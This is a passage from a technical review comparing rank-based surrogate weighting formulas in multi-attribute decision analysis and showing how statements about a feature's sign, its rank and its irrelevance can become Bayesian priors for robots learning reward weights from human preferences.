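Barron and Barrett tested rank-based formulas in *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* and called all of them "surprisingly efficacious". ROC weights were the most accurate. The best-known figure for ROC weights comes from Edwards and Barron (1994), who reported that SMARTER, which uses them, performs about 98% as well as SMARTS, in which people give numerical weights. That figure is plausible as a share of the value obtained, but not as how often SMARTER picks the best option, because ROC weights miss the best option at least one time in ten, and often one time in five, in the simulations described below.

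Hit rates are good for comparing rules, but they exaggerate how much a person stands to lose. Many misses lead to only a small loss, because a rule is most likely to go wrong when two options are nearly tied. In the version of the car example where Car 2 scores 57 on A1, Car 2 comes first under rank-sum weights, but Car 3 comes first under the buyer's true weights. That counts as a complete miss, though the buyer loses only 5.6 points out of 78.7, or 7%.

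In *Weight approximations in multi-attribute decision models*, Roberts and Goodwin ran simulations similar to those that had for some years made ROC weights look clearly best. They found that ROC weights were suitable if people divided a fixed total among the attributes, but not if people rated each attribute freely and the analyst rescaled the ratings afterwards, as SMARTS analysts usually do. For the second case they derived rank order distribution (ROD) weights, which are close to rank-sum weights when there are many attributes.

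### The true weights decide the winner

The two studies' results differ because step 2 does not specify which of these two procedures generates the true weights. Free ratings give flatter weights on average.

Lakmayer and Danielson ran both, along with mixtures of the two. For each setting, they simulated ten batches of 100,000 decisions, each batch with a different random seed. The table shows average hit rates in per cent. "Fixed" means the true weights shared a fixed total, and "free" means they came from independent ratings.

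| Attributes and options | ROC, fixed | ROC, free | Rank-sum, fixed | Rank-sum, free | Sum reciprocal, fixed | Sum reciprocal, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 90.3 | 87.3 | 88.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.1 |
| 6 and 6 | 84.8 | 79.9 | 79.8 | 87.2 | 83.0 | 84.9 |
| 9 and 9 | 83.7 | 76.2 | 76.0 | 87.3 | 81.3 | 83.0 |
| 12 and 12 | 83.4 | 73.6 | 73.1 | 87.7 | 80.4 | 81.8 |

The batches differed by only a few tenths of a point, so chance can't explain these gaps. The choice of formula hardly matters with three attributes, but with twelve, ROC weights are ten points ahead of rank-sum weights under one assumption and fourteen points behind under the other.

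This result follows almost directly from the way the simulation works. A rule that picks by the average true weights gets the highest expected value that any rule can get from the order alone. Those averages are the ROC weights under a fixed total, and the ROD weights, which rank-sum weights closely resemble, under free ratings. So each formula wins on the assumption that produces it. (The best rule for hits is slightly different. It picks the option with the largest winning share, as in SMAA.)

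A simulation can show how much a wrong assumption lowers the hit rate, but not which assumption is true of people. Lakmayer and Danielson favour sum reciprocal weights as a hedge, and the table supports them if the aim is to avoid doing badly under either assumption. With twelve attributes, sum reciprocal weights trail the better specialised rule by 3 percentage points in one case and 6 in the other. In an even mixture of the two cases, their hit rate is 81%, slightly ahead of both specialised rules. Danielson reports another compromise from later work, in which rank exponent weights did best with an exponent of about 1.5 or 1.6 for most models of the decision maker.

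Critics have objected that random draws produce unnatural weights, with one attribute far ahead of the rest. Lakmayer and Danielson therefore repeated the simulations and redrew the weights whenever the top two differed by more than a set limit. As they tightened the limit, rank-sum weights did better and ROC weights did worse. A buyer who hesitated over which attribute to rank first probably has similar weights for the top two, which gives an analyst a reason to prefer the flatter rank-sum weights.

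Lakmayer and Danielson's tests of geometric weights also include two useful baselines, though they don't present them as such. A ratio of 1 gives every attribute equal weight, and a ratio of 0 gives all the weight to the top-ranked attribute. The true weights in these tests had uneven gaps between ranks, so the results aren't strictly comparable with those in the table above.

| | 3 attributes, 3 options | 9 attributes, 9 options |
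|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 66–72% | 47–59% |
| Top attribute alone | 78–87% | 31–46% |
| Sum reciprocal | 84–87% | 76–84% |

Picking the option that is best on the most important attribute works fairly well with three attributes but badly with nine. In both cases, equal weights pick the best option much less often than weights based on the attribute ranking. Even so, with nine options, equal weights pick the best one about half the time, compared with 11% for a random guess.

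The same runs show a risk in fixing the ratio in advance. Lakmayer and Danielson chose 0.75 for general use, and that works well with nine attributes. With three attributes and a fixed total, however, the rule picked the best option 76% of the time with a ratio of 0.75 and 92% of the time with a ratio of 0.3.

According to Sarabando and Dias, Barron and Barrett drew scores from both uniform and normal distributions and found no significant difference in the results. Lakmayer and Danielson (2025), in *Stability of Surrogate MCDA Weights Under Different Assumptions on Value Distributions*, set out to show that the performance of surrogate weights doesn't change with the distribution of the scores.

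If scores on 12 attributes are independent, the chance that one option beats another on all of them is 1 in 4,096, so nearly every option is non-dominated even without any trade-off between attributes. The attributes of real options can conflict more sharply. Stillwell and Edwards report that in a set of 31 non-dominated cars, 27 of the 55 correlations between attributes were negative, and six were below −0.6. Weights matter more for options like these, so the hit rates in the tables may well be too high for them.

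However, the average correlation can only be so negative. McClelland notes that if all pairs of *k* attributes have the same correlation, it can't be lower than −1/(k − 1). This limit is −1 for two attributes but only −0.14 for eight. In a real budget decision with four programmes, the average correlation was −0.33, which is the limit for four.

### Weights from real analyses

Comparing the formulas with weights that people have actually given is a more direct test, but it is much rarer than simulation. *On Ordinal Information-Based Weighting Methods and Comparison Analyses* (Chergui and Jiménez-Martín, 2024) lists 31 comparisons of weighting methods and decision rules, 21 of which used only simulated data.

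Burk and Nehring (2023), in *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis*, took a large sample of weights from real analyses, kept only their order, and measured how close eight formulas came to the original weights. Their main measure was Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared errors. They also used the average error, the largest error and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of shares differs from another. On average, sum reciprocal weights came closest on all four measures, and geometric weights with a ratio of 0.716 did just as well on three. Rank-sum weights were generally next, and ROC weights did relatively poorly.

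For four attributes, a ratio of 0.716 gives weights of 0.385, 0.276, 0.198 and 0.141. Car 3 then leads Car 2 by 3.6 points, compared with 8.4 under sum reciprocal weights and 16.8 under ROC weights. The two successful formulas, fixed ratio and sum reciprocal, nearly agree at six attributes, with top weights of 0.33 and 0.34. They differ more at ten, with top weights of 0.29 and 0.24, so an analyst with many attributes should try both.

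This is the best evidence so far against using ROC weights by default, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that weights closer to the originals don't always lead to better choices. An error in an attribute's weight does no harm when the options barely differ on that attribute, but a small error in another weight can change the choice.

The other problem is that elicited weights may not be people's true weights. Pöyhönen observed that people tend to move in even steps from whatever number they start with. Someone who gives the top attribute 100 points and counts down in even steps will produce weights much like rank-sum weights, whatever they care about. People who neglect attribute ranges may also distort the weights. Some of the flatter formulas' advantage could therefore come from people's habits in using numbers. Finding out how much would require a study that compares the weights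 with people's later choices.

Even if the averages are right, individual cases vary a great deal. Stillwell and Edwards had already reanalysed three real decisions in 1979.

The first was a choice among seven school desegregation plans in Los Angeles, with 144 detailed measures arranged in a tree. The plans' totals under every rank-based formula had a correlation of at least 0.98 with their totals under the school board's average weights. For equal weights, the correlation was at most 0.92. But all the methods, including equal weights, picked the same plan. Within the tree, the board's stated top weight was closest to the rank-sum formula's top weight in five of seven sets of weights, to the rank-reciprocal formula's in one, and to an equal weight in one.

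In the second, nuclear specialists had weighted seven attributes of six possible waste sites. The results Stillwell and Edwards report imply that, of the 15 pairs of sites, rank-sum weights put one in the wrong order, equal weights two and rank reciprocal weights five. Rank reciprocal weights gave the top attribute a weight of 0.39, while the specialists had given it 0.27.

The third used the Automobile Club's weights on the 31 non-dominated cars. Totals from rank reciprocal weights correlated best with the club's, at 0.93, compared with 0.80 for rank-sum weights and 0.73 for equal weights. Rank reciprocal weights had done worst on the waste sites, and an analyst could not have told from the two rankings which formula to use.

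### Formulas against worst-case rules

An analyst can also use maximin, minimax regret or central values instead of the formulas. Sarabando and Dias compared these rules with ROC weights on 5,000 random problems of each size, ranging from 5 to 15 attributes and 5 to 50 options.

| Rule | Average hit rate |
|---|---|
| ROC weights | 81% |
| Maximin | 67% |
| Minimax regret | 64% |
| Central value | 63% |

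Adding attributes slightly helped ROC weights but hurt the other rules, and adding options hurt the other rules more. Central values were the best of the three with five attributes and the worst with ten or fifteen.

Sarabando and Dias drew the true weights evenly from the set that the ranking allows, the assumption that favours ROC weights. That may account for part of the gap, but probably not all of it. In Lakmayer and Danielson's simulations with nine attributes and nine options, switching to free ratings made ROC weights pick the right option about eight points less often, and the gap here is at least fourteen points.

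Comparing hit rates is also slightly unfair to maximin and minimax regret, which protect against bad outcomes, because a hit rate doesn't measure that protection. Sarabando and Dias acknowledge that ROC weights don't show how much the person might lose, and they suggest using the regret-based rules to check. It is easy to do both. For the cars, ROC weights pick Car 3, and the regret calculation shows that Car 3 is at most 11 points worse than the best car.

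The study's results on shortlists are more original. If an analyst keeps the top two options by ROC weights, the truly best one is among them in about 90% of cases, and keeping three raises this to about 95%. These figures hold for lists of up to 50 options. The analyst can then focus on checking the scores of the remaining few or asking sharper questions about the weights. The top option by ROC weights was also one of the two truly best at least 90% of the time, which is some reassurance for a person who has to stop at one option.

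The rules that ignore small losses produce shortlists of varying length. With a tolerance of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, one or two options were quasi-optimal in 17% to 44% of cases, depending on problem size, and these included the best option more than 90% of the time. In many other cases no option qualified. Discarding quasi-dominated options at the same tolerance removed more than three quarters of the list in nearly every case, and it kept the best option over 90% of the time for all but one problem size. Raising the tolerance to 0.20 removed more options but lost the best one more often.

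When people could only rank the options on each attribute, not score them, the hit rate of ROC weights fell from 76–88% to 70–78%. Sarabando and Dias also warn that their results apply to plain rankings. If the answers include bounds and ratios, ROC weights may lose some of their advantage.

### A doubtful result about linear programming

Lakmayer and Danielson criticise optimisation more strongly, concluding that linear programming "performs the worst of all methods by a wide margin". This would be worrying if it were a general result, because linear programming is also the standard tool for testing dominance.

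The rule tested is maximax, which scores each option by the highest total it can reach under any admissible weights and picks the option with the highest score. The hit rates are strange, given that the rule is optimistic and there is no reason to expect it to do especially well.

| Options | Linear programming | Random guess |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.9% | 33.3% |
| 6 | 15.7% | 16.7% |
| 9 | 11.4% | 11.1% |
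| 12 | 8.4% | 8.3% |

A correct version of maximax should easily beat a random guess. One corner of the ranked set gives all the weight to the top attribute, so an option's highest total is never below its score on that attribute. In Lakmayer and Danielson's own simulations, choosing by that attribute alone found the best of three options 78% to 87% of the time. At the other corners, an option's total is its average score on the top two attributes, the top three and so on, and a high average is also a sign of a good option. For the four cars, maximax correctly picks Car 3, which has a maximum of 89 against 77.25 for Car 2.

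They suggest that the program has the wrong goal because it uses the ranking only to restrict the weights. That could explain a mediocre score, but not a score that matches guessing at every size. They also tried adding minimum gaps between the weights, taken from the average gaps in their simulated data. This should have pushed the rule towards the successful formulas, but with three options it still scored 33.8%.

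A mistake in the code seems more likely. The printed constraints for the program put the weights in order but don't require them to sum to 1. If the code also left out that requirement, every option's total could grow without limit, so the choice of winner would be arbitrary. This is a guess, but that mistake would produce exactly these numbers.

Maximax may still be a poor rule. Sarabando and Dias also tested it, but left it out of their article because it consistently did worse than the other rules. Its poor results aren't a reason to keep dominated options, since dropping one can't lose any value as long as the person's ranking is correct.

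### Whether to ask for more than a ranking

So far the simulated people have ranked their attributes perfectly. In *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error*, Jia, Fischer and Dyer (1998) simulated people whose judgments of the weights were right on average but contained random errors. They compared equal weights, two rank-based formulas (ROC and rank-sum) and ratio judgments such as "A counts twice as much as B". Ratio judgments led to better choices than the rank-based formulas when the errors were small or moderate, and did no worse when the errors were large. Ratio judgments and both rank-based formulas did far better than equal weights, and ROC weights did better than rank-sum weights.

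Noisy numbers never did worse than a ranking, probably because an error large enough to distort a ratio badly can also reverse the order. Suppose the true weights are 0.6 and 0.4, a ratio of 1.5. If a person doubles the ratio by mistake, the first weight becomes 0.75, the same as the ROC weight. If the person halves it, the first weight becomes 0.43 and the order is reversed. An analyst who kept only that reversed order would use the ROC weight of 0.25, which is even further from the true 0.6.

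Jia, Fischer and Dyer conclude that ratios are usually worth the extra effort, and that rankings are a good substitute when they aren't. This conclusion depends on the errors being random. If people space their numbers evenly out of habit, or let the starting value decide the spread, the errors are all in the same direction and don't average out. A ranking removes these distortions but not range neglect, which can reverse the order itself.

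Describing the gaps between attributes in words gives more information than a ranking but less than exact weights. Lakmayer and Danielson tested formulas that use the number of steps between neighbouring attributes, as in "slightly" or "much" more important. Averaged over the different ways of drawing the true weights, the cardinal sum reciprocal formula had a hit rate of 93% with three attributes and three options, compared with 86% for the version that uses only the ranking. With twelve of each, the hit rates were 81% and 79%.

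However, the formula has to suit the extra information. With twelve attributes, the cardinal version of rank reciprocal weights picked the right option only 58% of the time, against 72% for the plain version. The cardinal version makes each weight proportional to 1 divided by the attribute's position on the scale, so three attributes at positions 1, 4 and 7 get weights of 0.72, 0.18 and 0.10. When the gaps between positions are large, the top attribute gets nearly all the weight.

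These gains are probably the most an analyst could get, because the simulation gives each formula the attributes' exact positions on the scale. A real person who says "much more important" may mean one and a half times the weight or five times. For a close decision, such as the one between Cars 2 and 3, it would be safer to ask whether A2 counts at least twice as much as A3, since that answer means the same thing to everyone.

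## Writing signs, order and irrelevance into a prior over rewards

A surrogate formula turns a ranking into weights that later evidence doesn't change. But a robot usually keeps collecting evidence, for example by watching demonstrations or asking which of two movements the person prefers. It has to combine that evidence with what the person said earlier about signs, order and irrelevance, and the two may conflict. Bayesian inference does this by encoding the earlier statements as a prior, a probability distribution over the weights, and updating it with each later demonstration or answer.

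### How a choice updates the weights

Suppose a robot shows someone two trajectories, A and B, and asks which they prefer. A common model of the answer is

P(picks A | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β w·(φ(A) − φ(B)))).

The person usually picks the trajectory with the higher reward, and mistakes are most likely when the rewards are close. The number β measures reliability. At zero every answer is a coin toss, and as β grows the mistakes disappear. Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

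P(w | answers) ∝ P(w) × P(first answer | w) × P(second answer | w) × …

Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, apply the same rule to three kinds of evidence. Demonstrations, physical corrections and preferences each contribute a factor, assuming they are independent once the weights are fixed. Mehta and Losey also note a weakness in that the robot needs its list of features in advance. If the person cares about something that isn't on the list, no prior over the weights can express it.

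Priors of this kind go back at least to 2007, when Ramachandran and Amir inferred rewards from an expert's actions in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They put the prior on the reward of each state, not on feature weights, though the two coincide if every state has its own feature. For problems where most states have negligible reward, they suggested a Gaussian or Laplace prior, both of which peak at zero. They also proved that the best policy on average is the optimal one for the mean reward under the posterior. So, as with the expected-value rule for cars, the final choice depends only on the average weights, though the rest of the distribution still matters for learning.

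### Direction

If the person says that more of a feature is better, the simplest prior is a Gaussian cut off at zero:

p(w) = (2 / (η√(2π))) exp(−w²/2η²) for w ≥ 0, and p(w) = 0 for w < 0.

*Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, by Parpart, Jones and Love, uses this half-Gaussian for every cue whose direction is known in advance. The parameter η sets the weight's typical size; the mean is about 0.8η.

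A softer version keeps both halves of the Gaussian but gives them different shares of the probability. If sign answers are right 90% of the time, the positive half gets 90% and the negative half 10%. Another option is to shift the Gaussian. With standard deviation *s* and mean 1.28*s*, the weight again has a 90% chance of being positive.

If the person said only which direction was better, the split Gaussian represents that statement more faithfully than the shifted one. Shifting the Gaussian cuts the chance of a weight within 0.1*s* of zero from 8% to 3.5%, which adds a claim that the feature matters.

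Market researchers have long used cut-off priors in conjoint analysis, which estimates how much buyers value each aspect of a product. *Incorporating Prior Knowledge into the Analysis of Conjoint Studies* presents a Bayesian method for including ordinal knowledge, such as that buyers prefer to pay less for the same product. A worked example in SAS's software manual *The MCMC Procedure* constrains both order and sign. Its prior is a multivariate Gaussian restricted to the region where the coefficients of three price bands decrease in order and the coefficient of a feature called "counter balanced" is positive.

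### Order

When the signs are known and every weight is non-negative, a ranking restricts the prior to w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ. If the weights have independent and identical priors, all n! orders are equally likely before the ranking, so the ranking multiplies the density by n! where that order holds and sets it to zero elsewhere.

The shape of the original prior then decides how steeply the average weights fall. For two attributes, the larger average weight has these shares of the total:

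| Prior for each weight before the ranking | Share of the top attribute |
|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and a maximum | 0.67 |
| Half-Gaussian | 0.71 |
| One-sided Laplace (exponential) | 0.75 |

For any number of attributes, the first is the rank-sum weight and the last is the ROC weight. An analyst who picks a prior for mathematical convenience therefore also picks a surrogate formula, and should expect the same disagreements between formulas to reappear until the evidence is strong enough to settle them.

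An order can rank signed weights or their magnitudes, and confusing the two produces a wrong prior. Suppose the true weights for a coffee-carrying robot are 0.6 on distance from the laptop, 0.3 on keeping the cup upright and −0.5 on height above the table. The order is laptop, cup, table by signed weight, but laptop, table, cup by magnitude. Someone who says the table matters more than the cup means |w(table)| ≥ |w(cup)|, so a prior that requires w(table) ≥ w(cup) excludes the true weights.

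If the robot knows the signs, it can flip the sign of the features with negative weights and then treat the importance ranking as an ordinary ranking of weights. If it doesn't, the ranking can't help it choose until it has some evidence about the signs. Under a prior that is symmetric around zero, every admissible weight vector has an equally likely mirror image with all its signs reversed. The average weights therefore stay at zero, and every trajectory has the same expected reward.

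### Irrelevant features, named and unnamed

When the person names a feature that makes no difference, the natural prior is a narrow Gaussian centred on zero:

p(w) ∝ exp(−λw²/2),

where λ is the precision, or 1 divided by the variance. A larger λ holds the weight closer to zero.

"Only a few features matter" is a different kind of answer because it doesn't identify the features. One way to express it is to give every weight a Laplace prior, p(w) = (1/2b) exp(−|w|/b), which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. But the difference is modest. At the same variance, a Laplace weight has about a 9.5% chance of falling within 0.1b of zero, compared with 5.6% for a Gaussian weight. The Laplace prior also gives zero probability to a weight of exactly zero. The most probable weight vector often contains zeros, but the posterior average generally doesn't.

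A spike-and-slab prior expresses the statement more directly. Each weight is exactly zero with some probability, say 60%, and otherwise comes from a wide Gaussian. It requires more computation, since eight features give 256 patterns of zero and non-zero weights to consider.

Knowing which features are irrelevant helps the robot more than knowing only how many are. Suppose four of eight features are irrelevant. If the person names those four, the robot has four weights left to learn, but if the person says only that four of the eight matter, the robot must also work out which four, from 70 possible sets.

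When two features always vary together, like the distances to a laptop and to the person sitting behind it, no amount of choice data can show which one matters. If the choices show only that the two weights sum to 0.6, a Gaussian prior favours an equal split, 0.3 and 0.3. A Laplace prior gives all splits with non-negative weights the same density, since it depends only on the sum of the absolute values. A spike-and-slab prior can favour giving the whole 0.6 to one feature, but it doesn't identify which one. If the person says that the laptop is switched off and doesn't matter, a narrow prior around zero on the laptop's weight assigns nearly all of the 0.6 to the distance from the person.

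For weights that are shares of a fixed total, the usual prior is a Dirichlet distribution, with density proportional to w₁^(α₁−1) × … × wₙ^(αₙ−1). Attribute *i* gets an average share of αᵢ divided by the sum of all the alphas. If every alpha is 1, the distribution is flat. If they are all well below 1, most of the probability lies near vectors dominated by a few attributes. An analyst can mark the last of four attributes as nearly irrelevant with alphas of 1, 1, 1 and 0.1, which give it about 3% of the weight on average. *VRM* (2026) uses a Dirichlet prior in a model that scores a language model's responses. The model assumes that people judge each response against several objectives, using hidden weights.

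### When an answer may be wrong

Suppose a person's statements about direction are right 90% of the time, and the robot's prior gives both signs equal probability. After the person says that more distance is better, the odds of a positive weight are 9 to 1. The robot then shows two trajectories that differ only in distance, and the person picks the one with less distance. If people make the choice that fits their weight 75% of the time, this choice is three times as likely under a negative weight as under a positive one, so the odds fall to 3 to 1. A second contrary choice makes the odds even, and a third makes a negative weight three times as likely as a positive one.

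A hard cut-off at zero gives a positive weight infinite prior odds, so no number of contrary choices can make the robot infer a negative one. If the person wants less of the feature, the posterior concentrates just above zero and the robot treats the feature as almost irrelevant. If other features vary along with this one, their weights shift to fit the choices, so those weights become wrong too.

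Market researchers have run into the same problem with polyhedral methods, which keep a set of admissible weights and narrow it with every answer, much as an analyst does when testing for dominance. *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* observes that these methods let response errors propagate and implicitly assume a uniform prior, and proposes versions that allow for errors and informative priors. *Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* also notes that the polyhedral approach performs worse when people often answer wrongly.

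Irrelevance can also be hard or soft. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses language instructions to infer a mask marking which parts of the state are relevant when a robot carries a mug. One variant sets the inputs marked irrelevant to zero, while another uses the mask in the loss that trains the reward model. If the mask is wrong, the first variant has deleted information that the model would need to correct the error.

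Hard constraints are still useful because the tests for dominance depend on them. They make sense for facts such as "cheaper is better, other things being equal", but less sense for rankings, because people often neglect attribute ranges.

A soft order answer needs some care near the boundary. Someone whose two weights are almost equal may well put them in the wrong order, but is much less likely to do so if one is five times the other. A fixed error rate misses this. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, use a model that captures it. After each comparison of two driving trajectories, they asked which feature was most responsible for the person's preference. In their model, the chance that the person names feature *f* is proportional to

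exp(β_f · |w_f| · |Φ_f(A) − Φ_f(B)|),

where Φ_f is the feature's total over the trajectory and β_f measures the reliability of these answers. (One of their formulas has the signed weight in place of |w_f|, which works only if no weight is negative.) Suppose three features contribute 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2 to the difference in reward. With β_f = 2.5, the person names them with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. The question concerns the weight multiplied by an actual difference, so it is a kind of swing question. The answer doesn't rank the weights themselves unless the differences are equal.

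Basu and colleagues estimated the reliability in a pilot study as 3.8 but used the more cautious 2.5. They then simulated people both more and less reliable than that. When the simulated people named features at random, learning was about as good as from comparisons alone, and it improved steadily as they became more accurate. A low estimate of reliability therefore seems fairly safe in this setting, but a high one is riskier because the method approaches a hard cut-off as the assumed reliability grows.

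Reliability can also vary from one statement to the next. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, combine a physical correction, such as a nudge of the steering wheel, with what the person says at the same time. A language model first marks which features the statement is about. It then proposes a change μ in each weight, with a confidence score that determines a variance σ², small when the statement is clear. If *v* is the prior variance of a weight and ΔΦ is the change in its feature caused by the nudge, the update is

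new weight = old weight + (σ²ΔΦ + μ) / (1 + σ²/v).

Say a driver nudges the car away from a traffic cone, with ΔΦ = 0.5, and the language model proposes μ = 0.8 for the weight on distance to the cone. With v = 1 and a clear statement from the driver (σ² = 0.1), the weight rises by 0.77, almost entirely because of the statement. With a vague statement (σ² = 10), it rises by 0.53, mostly because of the nudge. The nudge also moved the car sideways in its lane, but the driver didn't mention the lane, so the method gives the lane weight a narrow prior, for example v = 0.01. If the sideways change is also 0.5, σ² is 10 and μ is zero, the lane weight changes by only 0.005.

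The narrow prior in this method is centred on the current weight, not on zero. A driver who talks about cones is saying that this correction isn't about lanes, not that lanes are irrelevant to driving. If the prior were centred on zero, the robot would lose what it had already learned about lanes.

### A different prior for each group of features

Merker and colleagues start from demonstrations that may have taught the robot some features well and others badly. Someone guiding a robot arm that holds a cup of coffee might concentrate on the laptop and ignore how close the arm comes to a bystander. The demonstrations still produce a posterior for the bystander feature, but it reflects how the person happened to move the arm. Merker and colleagues therefore sort the features into three groups and edit the posterior separately for each.

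They first draw samples from the posterior and fit a Gaussian to them, with means μ and covariance matrix Σ. They then build a new Gaussian as follows.

| Group | Mean | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Well-shown features | Keep μ | Inverse of this group's block of Σ |
| Under-taught features | 0 | 0, so the density is flat |
| Irrelevant features | 0 | λ for each feature, chosen as below |

All the entries that link one group to another are zero, so a correlation that came from careless demonstrations doesn't cause what the robot later learns about the bystander to change its beliefs about the laptop. The flat part is bounded because the weight vector must stay inside the ball of radius 1.

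A language model decides which features are irrelevant. It gets the task description and the feature list ten times per feature, and votes each time. If a majority of the votes are for "irrelevant", the feature's precision is

λ = (share of votes for "irrelevant") × (median precision of the well-shown features).

Suppose the demonstrations give the laptop a weight of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the cup's uprightness 0.5 with 0.125, and the height above the table −0.4 with 0.2. The precisions are 100, 64 and 25, with a median of 64. If the apple on the table gets nine of ten votes for irrelevance, its weight has a precision of 0.9 × 64 = 57.6 and a standard deviation of 0.13. The bystander's weight has a flat prior, and if the other weights are at their means, the unit ball limits it to between −0.48 and 0.48. A statement such as "keep away from me" would rule out the negative half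 of that range. Merker and colleagues don't include sign answers in the prior, but adding them would be easy.

The prior on the apple's weight is soft, so the robot can recover from a wrong vote, though slowly. The prior density at a weight of 0.4 is about a hundredth of the density at zero. If two trajectories differ only in distance from the apple, a person with zero weight on it picks either with probability 1/2. A single choice can therefore favour 0.4 over zero by a factor of at most 2, and the robot needs at least seven such choices to offset the prior's factor of 100.

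The vote share has only a modest effect on the prior while a feature is classed as irrelevant. The apple's standard deviation is 0.125 if the vote is unanimous and 0.16 if only six of ten votes are for "irrelevant". With five votes, the feature leaves the irrelevant group and its prior may become flat. A spike-and-slab prior that uses the vote share as the probability of a zero weight would avoid that jump, but the votes would need to be checked for calibration.

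Flattening also has a drawback. If the robot wrongly decides that someone taught a feature badly, it discards correct information and has to ask for it again.

### Choosing the next comparison

The prior also determines which question is most useful. Merker and colleagues choose the comparison with the largest expected information gain, the amount by which the answer should reduce uncertainty about the weights. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, use the same criterion in a form that is easier to calculate:

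information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty that would remain if the weights were known.

The second term measures the noise in the person's answers. Both terms are entropies in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Suppose the robot knows the person wants it to keep away from the laptop, but thinks the bystander's weight is equally likely to be positive or negative. It could show any of three pairs of trajectories.

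| What differs between A and B | Chance of A if the weight is positive | Chance of A if it is negative | Uncertainty about the answer | Noise | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the bystander | 75% | 25% | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Distance from the laptop | 75% | 75% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Almost nothing | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The robot can learn about the bystander only from the first pair. The under-taught features have the widest priors, so comparisons that vary them tend to have the largest gains. The block-wise prior therefore steers the questions toward those features without a separate rule.

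A robot that trusts the careless demonstrations might instead be 90% sure of the wrong sign for the bystander. The first pair's expected gain is then only 0.07 bits, so a question about something else may have a higher expected gain. Even if the robot does ask about the bystander, two typical answers only bring the odds back to even, where the flattened prior starts.

We can also use the criterion to compare different kinds of question. Starting from even odds, asking directly about the sign yields 0.53 bits if the answer is right 90% of the time, nearly three times as much as the first comparison in the table. Mindermann and colleagues also let people set a few weights themselves after watching how those weights affect the agent's behaviour, while the other weights stay fixed at known values. Their algorithm uses information gain to choose which weights to leave free and which values to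 fix for the rest.

Basu and colleagues measure a question's usefulness without subtracting the noise. They choose the question expected to remove the most probability from the possible weights. For an ordinary comparison, their formula reduces to the sum of p(1 − p) over the possible answers, where *p* is each answer's overall probability. This gives 0.5 both for the useful first pair in the table and for the useless third one. Letting simulated people say "I don't know" about features improved learning, but learning became much worse when the algorithm also took this possibility into account while choosing questions. The formula's tendency to score useful and useless questions alike may help to explain this, and Basu and colleagues also suspect that their selection criterion was the cause.

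Merker and colleagues add an explanation to each comparison, asking the person to focus on the features the robot is unsure about. They assume the person ignores the other features and leave those out of the choice model. This makes the answer easier to interpret, but the answer then contains no direct evidence about trade-offs with the ignored features. A person who looks only at the distance from the bystander can show that more distance is better, but not how much closer to the laptop they would let the robot move in exchange. To learn that, the robot has to ask about both features together at some point.

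### Rankings in a text classifier

*The Constrained Weight Space SVM* (Small, Wallace and colleagues, 2011) uses rankings of word weights to train a classifier. For film reviews, the weights should decrease from "terrific" to "lively" to "muddy" to "terrible". The ranking is of signed weights, so "terrible" comes last even though it is as informative as "terrific".

They start from a support vector machine, which looks for small weights that separate positive from negative examples with few errors. In the simplest version, the expert only sorts words into positive and negative. For every positive word *a* and negative word *b*, the program requires wₐ − w_b ≥ ρ, where ρ is a gap, and it subtracts Cρ from the objective it minimises. A larger gap lowers the objective, but enough contrary examples can outweigh that reduction.

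This is a shifted Gaussian in another form. Without the training examples and the limits on each weight, the program minimises half the sum of squared weights minus C times the sum of the gaps. At the minimum, each positive term has a weight of C times the number of negative terms, and each negative term has a weight of −C times the number of positive terms. In one of their tasks, a clinician supplied 70 positive and 11 negative terms for screening medical abstracts. Each negative term's weight is therefore shifted more than six times as far from zero as each positive term's, only because there are fewer negative terms.

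The version for full rankings sums only the gaps between neighbouring groups. With one word per group, the three gaps from "terrific" to "terrible" sum to w(terrific) − w(terrible), because the weights of the two middle words cancel out. The program as Small and colleagues write it allows negative gaps, so it does nothing to keep "lively" above "muddy". If their software did forbid negative gaps, the order was a hard constraint.

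A more elaborate version avoids this by using one scale for all the gaps on the positive side and another for those on the negative side. The expert chooses the pattern of the gaps, for example an exponential curve, and the training data determine the scales. The exponential pattern is the same as geometric surrogate weights. An analyst could use any surrogate formula in this way, taking the proportions from the ranking and learning from choices how much the whole group of attributes matters.

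### Simple rules as very strong priors

Psychologists have long studied a rule called tallying, which counts the cues that favour each option and picks the option with the most. For predicting a football match, the cues might be league position, the last result, home advantage and recent goals. Tallying is equivalent to giving every cue the same weight, with the signs known.

Parpart and colleagues show that tallying is also a limit of Bayesian inference. They give every cue a half-Gaussian prior in its known direction and let the prior's width, η, shrink towards zero. All the weights shrink too, but the ratios between their averages approach 1. The prior becomes so strong that the data can't change the weights, and because it is equally wide for every cue, the weights differ only in sign. A very large η gives ordinary regression with the signs fixed. On each of 20 standard data sets, some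 intermediate prior strength predicted better than tallying.

A Laplace prior with known signs has the same limit. Laplace priors favour a few large weights, but this one doesn't specify which cues should have them, so the average weights stay equal. The limit is therefore not "take-the-best", a rule that decides by the most valid cue that distinguishes the options. Parpart and colleagues obtain that rule from a different model, whose prior suppresses information about how the cues vary together.

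The same reasoning applies to rankings. As a prior restricted to w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ ≥ 0 becomes extremely strong, the ratios of the average weights approach those in the prior. For a one-sided Laplace prior, these are the ratios of the ROC weights. Using a surrogate formula therefore amounts to being so sure of the prior that no later choice could change it. That does no harm when there are no later choices, but a robot that will see hundreds of them should use a weaker prior.

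## What such priors have gained in experiments

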